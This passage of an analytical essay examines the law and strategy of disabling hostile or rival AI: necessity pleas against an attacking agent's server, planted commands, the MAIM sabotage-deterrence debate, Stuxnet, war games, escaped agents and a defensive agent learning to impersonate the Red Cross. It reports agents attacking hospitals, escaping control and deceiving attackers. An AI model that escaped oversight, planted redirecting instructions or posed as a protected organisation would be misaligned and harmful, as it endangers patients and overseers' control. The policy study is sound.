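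This case is about as favourable to that plea as any could be. Hospital care is an essential interest, and the harm is under way. The hardest condition to meet is that the operation must be the only way to stop the harm. If Japanese network companies can block the server's address, or the hospitals can disconnect for an hour without endangering patients, the plea fails. It also fails if disabling the server would not help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face moved between several relays, and against similar agents Japan might violate another country's sovereignty and gain only a few minutes.

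Japan therefore needs evidence about the server more than about the group. It has to show that the agent is running there now and controls the attack, that the hospitals face grave harm within hours, and that milder measures have failed or would be too late. It also has to know enough about the machine's other uses to be confident that stopping it would not, for example, take down the host country's emergency telephone line. That may require looking inside the server, which is one reason to proceed in stages. Officers would read first, suspend the agent if what they find confirms their suspicion, and delete files only if suspension fails. International law sets no fixed standard of proof for such decisions. But the International Court of Justice requires fully conclusive evidence for the gravest accusations against states, and a government that expects to explain itself later should keep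 a complete record.

If the host government replies and refuses to help, states that accept the duty of due diligence would hold that it is now knowingly allowing the attack and that Japan could suspend the agent as a countermeasure. Japan would have to prove that the government knew about the attack, that it could have acted, and that the attack was serious. A poor country that tries to help but has no one able to trace the machine has fulfilled the duty, so Japan would have to rely on necessity instead. Japan would bear the consequences of getting the facts wrong, because a state takes countermeasures at its own peril, according to the commission's commentary.

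Japan might also owe compensation for material loss even when its plea of necessity succeeds, because the articles leave that question open. This possibility mostly helps governments, which bring claims against one another. A small business that shared the server would probably have to persuade its own government to take up its case, which it can do only if someone tells it what happened. Even a plea that succeeds between states would not necessarily stop the host country's prosecutors from charging the officers under its own computer crime law.

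These rules also apply to planted commands. If Japanese police put text on a hospital's network that makes the agent wipe its own server abroad, the country hosting the server can complain of the damage, even though the police acted in Japan. If the hospital plants the text on its own initiative, Japan isn't automatically responsible. But a government that knows its companies' planted commands are damaging machines in other countries, and does nothing, could face the same complaint of failing in due diligence that Japan would make against a host country that ignored its call.

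## Sabotaging a rival state's AI

A government may want to disable another country's AI even if that AI has attacked nobody. Some strategists fear that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, could dominate all the others. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and that governments should use the threat of sabotage to build a stable system of mutual deterrence. The paper calls this system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

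MAIM is the fifth and most distant kind of sabotage, an attack on the operator's model, data or computing facility. It would respond to research rather than a break-in, so the saboteur could not claim to be stopping an intruder.

### How the threat is meant to work

If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Both possibilities threaten its rivals' survival, so they have a strong reason to disrupt the project, and a state that expects disruption has less reason to start one.

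The clearest danger point, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They describe a ladder of responses to a project that comes too close:

1. **Spying.** Intelligence agencies hack the rival's AI companies or recruit their staff to learn how far the work has got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model, perhaps in a way that looks like bad luck.
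3. **Open cyberattack.** The target is the data centre's chips, cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles, drones or saboteurs destroy the data centre.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds grimmer possibilities, including assassinating researchers and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States to burn out electronics across the continent.

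The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. But MAIM threatens to act first, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and say that American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme is the better comparison. They argue that MAIM therefore does not need reliable attribution, because the prospect of losing the project deters a state even if no one could prove who was responsible.

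Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research institute, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on the futility of striking first, he says, whereas MAIM depends on a first strike succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly reply that their case rests on features of AI and that they drew the nuclear parallel only to explain it. But then the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would keep the peace.

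### Seeing the danger in time

Progress in AI is much harder to observe from abroad than a missile launch, which satellites can detect. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting work on superintelligence, doubts that anyone could enforce a red line around automated research. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he points out that AI already speeds up AI research and that the speed-up will grow smoothly, so a government could approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict their own models' abilities, which may also improve after training, so a foreign intelligence agency will struggle even more.

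Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Abecassis considers days or weeks possible. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

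Vague thresholds deter best when both sides can at least recognise an obvious violation, so the cyberattack example is less helpful than it looks. Everybody would know that a cyberattack had blacked out the United States, even if nobody had said beforehand how large a blackout would count. But a recursion could take place in a data centre that looks the same from outside as it did the month before.

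Inspections would help a great deal, and Hendrycks and colleagues want them and expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs the inspections to detect. The state could threaten something else instead, such as the rival's other industries, but the rival would probably resist that as it would any other blackmail. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the same difficulty and appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

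Poor intelligence nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in 2026. During that spring's war with Iran, a report circulated through the American military alleging that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). Forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, and officials found the error shortly before the operation (Geo News, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*, 2026).

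Sailors who boarded the ship could have looked in the hold, but an official who suspects that a foreign laboratory has automated its research has no such simple check and is probably using AI tools to sift the evidence. Somebody also caught this mistake before anyone acted, and a system built on the fear of acting too late would put pressure on the people who do that checking.

### Stuxnet and the limits of sabotage

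States have sabotaged one another's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists operations against Nazi Germany, North Korea and Iran as precedents. The closest to MAIM is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, and Hendrycks and colleagues also invoke it. American and Israeli intelligence agencies are widely believed to have built the worm, though neither government has officially admitted it.

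Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at very high speed. Its control equipment was not connected to the internet, so the Stuxnet worm travelled on USB sticks and through local networks. When it reached a computer used to program Siemens industrial controllers, it checked for the arrangement of motor drives that the plant used. If it found a match, it changed the speed of the centrifuges from time to time until some broke, and hid its changes from the engineers.

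Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service. Abecassis estimates that the worm damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010. American officials privately estimated that the wider sabotage campaign had set the programme back by 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts thought the effect was much smaller, or even that the attack had taught Iran to run its plant better.

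The worm also spread well beyond Natanz. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran and the rest in scores of other countries. It did little direct harm outside Natanz because its destructive part ran only on equipment that matched the target. A similar check would make a planted command less dangerous to bystanders. But owners still had to clean their machines, and ordinary criminals soon began exploiting one of the previously unknown Windows flaws that Stuxnet had used. The worm's escape also led to its discovery, which ended the operation.

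Iran is generally thought to have retaliated for Stuxnet. From 2011 to 2013, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, and American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Stuxnet's role in motivating these attacks is uncertain, since Iran was also under heavy sanctions. Neither attack led to a military exchange.

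Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not resolve the dispute over it. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment and let in inspectors, until the United States withdrew from it in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz. Over fifteen years the states involved had moved from spying to a worm to air strikes, the same order as the MAIM ladder. The most peaceful period was the one with inspections, which supports the verification that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend and counts against sabotage without it.

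### Stopping a project with many sites

An AI project is in some ways an easier target than Natanz. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. Laboratories' security is lax, and a few suppliers make the necessary chips. Protecting all this would take years and slow the work, which would be a partial success for the rival.

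Sabotaging a rival state's AI is harder in other ways. Developers watch training runs closely and save copies regularly, so they can return to the last good copy if they notice tampering. Abecassis adds that data centres have different makes of chip and different operators. A worm that attacked the hardware would probably reach only some of the chips before engineers switched off the power. Mazarr and RAND colleagues counted hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and concluded that neither country could hit all the targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

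Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which teams play governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects. Abecassis has not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development. These games are a small sample of invented scenarios, but their results agree with what happened to Iran's programme.

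The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a government from racing to build superintelligence. Suppose the government would gain G from getting there first and lose L if sabotage stopped its project. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worthwhile on average when (1 − s) × G is greater than s × L, or when s is below G ÷ (G + L). If the gain is ten times the loss, sabotage has to succeed at least 91% of the time to deter the government. The more the prize resembles the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the more reliable the sabotage must be. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more dangerous than threatening the project alone. A cautious government might give up at lower odds of sabotage than the formula implies, because leaders dislike losing enormous investments.

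Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. It could steer a determined rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival still refuses talks and inspections, other states learn something about its intentions. This is a fair defence of a more modest aim, because a system that slows a race without starting a war is worth having.

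Delaney also takes the threat seriously but doubts that it would work in most cases. Using China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader in AI, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. Delaney then puts the chance that China would act and delay American work by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war at 60%. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements and the result is imprecise, but readers who disagree with it can see which estimates they would have to dispute.

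### Whether sabotage would start the war

Critics fear that threatening sabotage would produce the conflict it is meant to prevent. Mazarr expects each side to search the other's AI work for signs of danger with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and to be ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. A state close to building superintelligence would also have a reason to hurry, since the system might help it block the strike.

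Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the AI race and would exist even without MAIM. States already spy on each other's laboratories, and a weak competitor such as Russia might prefer a preventive war to domination by a rival. An agreed escalation ladder at least lets each side warn the other with a small step before taking a large one. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questions whether the United States or China would gain the decisive lead that would justify sabotage, since they may be only months apart.

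*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Philip Root (2026), gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support. Root models the race as a game in which the two countries each choose whether to cooperate or sabotage. Both would grow richest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to the model made the competition worse. Cooperation became possible only when Root included risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or a loss of control over it. The result depends on the payoffs Root assumed, and it is at best a prediction that states will sabotage each other, which gives no reason to think that they would be safe.

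A more practical disagreement is whether to protect data centres. MAIM works only while projects stay vulnerable, so its supporters want states to avoid hardening them drastically. Delaney notes that a consistent supporter would not try to defend laboratories against the most capable foreign spies, and would build data centres in remote places so that attacks killed fewer people. Mazarr instead recommends that states disperse, conceal and defend their facilities while promising not to attack those of the other side. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience ahead of both racing and restricting progress.

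Hardening AI projects against attack could make things worse if it came too late. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Whether this matters depends mostly on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come unevenly, through many small steps, so no single month would offer a chance of total dominance. If that is right, states can tolerate a well-protected rival and have no urgent reason to sabotage it. But if recursive self-improvement can open up a huge lead within months, the same protected data centre looks like preparation for conquest. Nobody can yet show which view is right, and a policy that is dangerous under one should not assume the other. Resilience seems the better choice on present evidence, mainly because it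 would do little harm if the fear turned out to be exaggerated.

International law provides little justification for the more severe forms of sabotage. A missile strike on a data centre is a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war, but building a powerful system on one's own territory is far from an actual or imminent armed attack. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel said would be used to make weapons. A state also could not justify such a strike as a peacetime countermeasure, because countermeasures must respond to an earlier unlawful act by the other state and may not involve force.

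### What surveys and war games show

Research on cyber operations gives more support to the lower steps. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) describe a debate over whether governments react to how much damage an attack does or to how the attacker did it. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in a 2019 survey experiment on Americans. They described attacks with comparable damage and varied whether the attacker had used hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons. People were less willing to respond with force to a cyberattack than to the other attacks.

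In *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano used simulations and surveys to test whether cyber operations push decision-makers towards military force. They concluded that such operations do not, and that hacking can offer a way out of a crisis because it lets leaders respond without shooting. Their participants came from the United States, Russia and Israel, according to C4ISRNET's *Why more research is needed to craft good cyber policy* (2020).

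*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports an online experiment with 800 respondents. Those deciding for states chose to limit escalation about 43% of the time, and their choice seemed to depend partly on whether the states were democracies or autocracies. In a related game set in a weak and corrupt country, players acting as the government tended to hack their domestic opponents, who used hacking to blackmail the government with leaks.

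The most relevant experiment for MAIM is a nuclear crisis game in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), in which 580 players acted as a country's leaders. Some teams had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in their own secret access was more dangerous because it encouraged players to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were also inclined to hand launch authority to subordinates or machines. Similarly, a government that believed it could switch off a rival's AI at will might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

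The studies share some weaknesses as evidence about MAIM. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research centre, objects that Jensen and Valeriano's research could not show that hacking calms a crisis, because they did not design it to test that. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* adds that no two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength have ever used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. Finally, the participants were reacting to attacks on power plants or networks, and nobody had told them that the other side was weeks away from world dominance.

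A rival could easily mistake spying, the first step on the MAIM ladder, for sabotage, the second. The access that lets an agency read a laboratory's files would often also let it destroy them, and the laboratory can't tell which the intruder intends. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reviews a similar problem in a possible crisis between the United States and China, where one side might mistake intelligence-gathering for preparation to attack and strike first. It also notes that studies find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation.

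Games about AI itself are more alarming, although fewer numbers are available. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which, according to its developers, governments that fell behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after a breakthrough. Those who thought the first country to get there would keep its advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures, which exist partly to catch errors like the one about the Chinese ship.

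The evidence suggests that hacking a rival's AI project is unlikely to cause a war by itself, at least while the stakes seem ordinary. It is much weaker evidence of how a rival would react if it believed everything was at stake, which is the only situation in which MAIM is supposed to operate.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July has added the worry that an AI nobody controls could provoke a war between two nuclear states. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) treats this as a new form of an old problem in nuclear strategy, in which a third party, usually a smaller country or a terrorist group, deliberately provokes such a war. If the United States and China were threatening to sabotage each other's AI, an escaped agent in a Chinese data centre would look very much like an American attack. According to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026), China's state security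 minister was already warning in September that American AI seriously endangered Chinese infrastructure.

### Defeating an enemy's AI in wartime

Once two states are at war, each may attack the other's military objectives, meaning things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite advantage. A model that picks targets for missiles clearly qualifies, as does the server it runs on. An army may break into that server, corrupt the model or bomb the building without first finding evidence of a particular attack.

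An attack is still unlawful if its planners expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. This is hard to judge for data centres, because one building may serve an air force, a hospital and a payroll company. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records a majority view among its experts that data is not an "object" in the legal sense, so merely deleting civilian records, such as a hospital's patient files, might not count as attacking a civilian object. Some governments and scholars reject this view.

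Deceiving the enemy is an old and lawful practice in war. The main treaty text, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of permitted ruses. Fake radar signals that confuse a drone clearly qualify, as does false text planted in files that an enemy agent will read. An army may lawfully do to an enemy's military agents nearly everything that a company might hesitate, for legal reasons, to do to a hostile agent.

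A state that sabotages a rival's weapon may count as the attacker if the weapon then hits something else. William Boothby, a retired senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, considers this in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). Suppose State B fires an AI-guided missile and State A interferes with it. If State A takes full control and steers the missile into something that belongs to State B, there is a strong argument that State A has become the attacker. If State A only knocks the missile off course, Boothby thinks the act of violence probably remains State B's. Many cases lie in between, and a missile that lands in a neutral country raises further questions, including whether either side knew where it would come down.

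Planted text tends to fall towards the more serious end of this range. Jamming pushes a weapon away from its target without choosing another, whereas an instruction can tell an agent what to do instead. Telling an enemy agent to abandon its mission is like deflection, but giving it new coordinates is much closer to taking the controls, and whoever does that should have to take the same precautions as if they were firing the weapon themselves.

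### Posing as the Red Cross

The 1977 Protocol forbids armies to kill, injure or capture an opponent by inviting their trust in a protection under the law of war and intending to betray that trust. This is called perfidy, and the standard example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire. A separate rule forbids improper use of the red cross emblem, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

A defensive agent could break the second rule without anyone telling it to. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) summarises an argument by Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese about autonomous agents that defend military networks. Such an agent might try many disguises and learn that attacks stop when its server looks like a Red Cross website. The attackers stop because they believe the disguise and do not want to harm a humanitarian organisation. The agent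 works so fast that it could adopt the trick before its supervisors noticed.

This would usually not be perfidy in the strict sense, because saving a server does not kill or capture anybody and no person intended to betray the attackers' trust. If the agent displayed the red cross emblem, that would still very probably be improper use. The Tallinn lawyers disagreed about whether imitating the organisation's web address would also be unlawful. The state would be responsible in any case, since the agent belongs to its armed forces.

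Faking the signs of a hospital would work especially well against an AI agent. A military that trains its agents to spare hospitals gives its enemy a reliable way to stop them, much as a context bomb exploits a commercial model's guardrails. But each successful fake gives the other side more reason to distrust such signs. If it tells its agents to ignore them, real hospitals lose their protection, and patients are harmed because the defender used the trick to save a server.

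Commanders can prevent a defensive agent from posing as a protected organisation more easily than they can prevent most AI misbehaviour, because the forbidden disguises are known in advance. Ordinary software outside the model can block the agent from publishing protected emblems, names and web addresses, just as a harness can refuse connections to machines that are not on an approved list. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also been working on a digital emblem that protected organisations could attach to their systems and attackers could verify. A cryptographic mark would be much harder for an agent to imitate than the look of a website, though it would help only if attacking agents were built to check for it.
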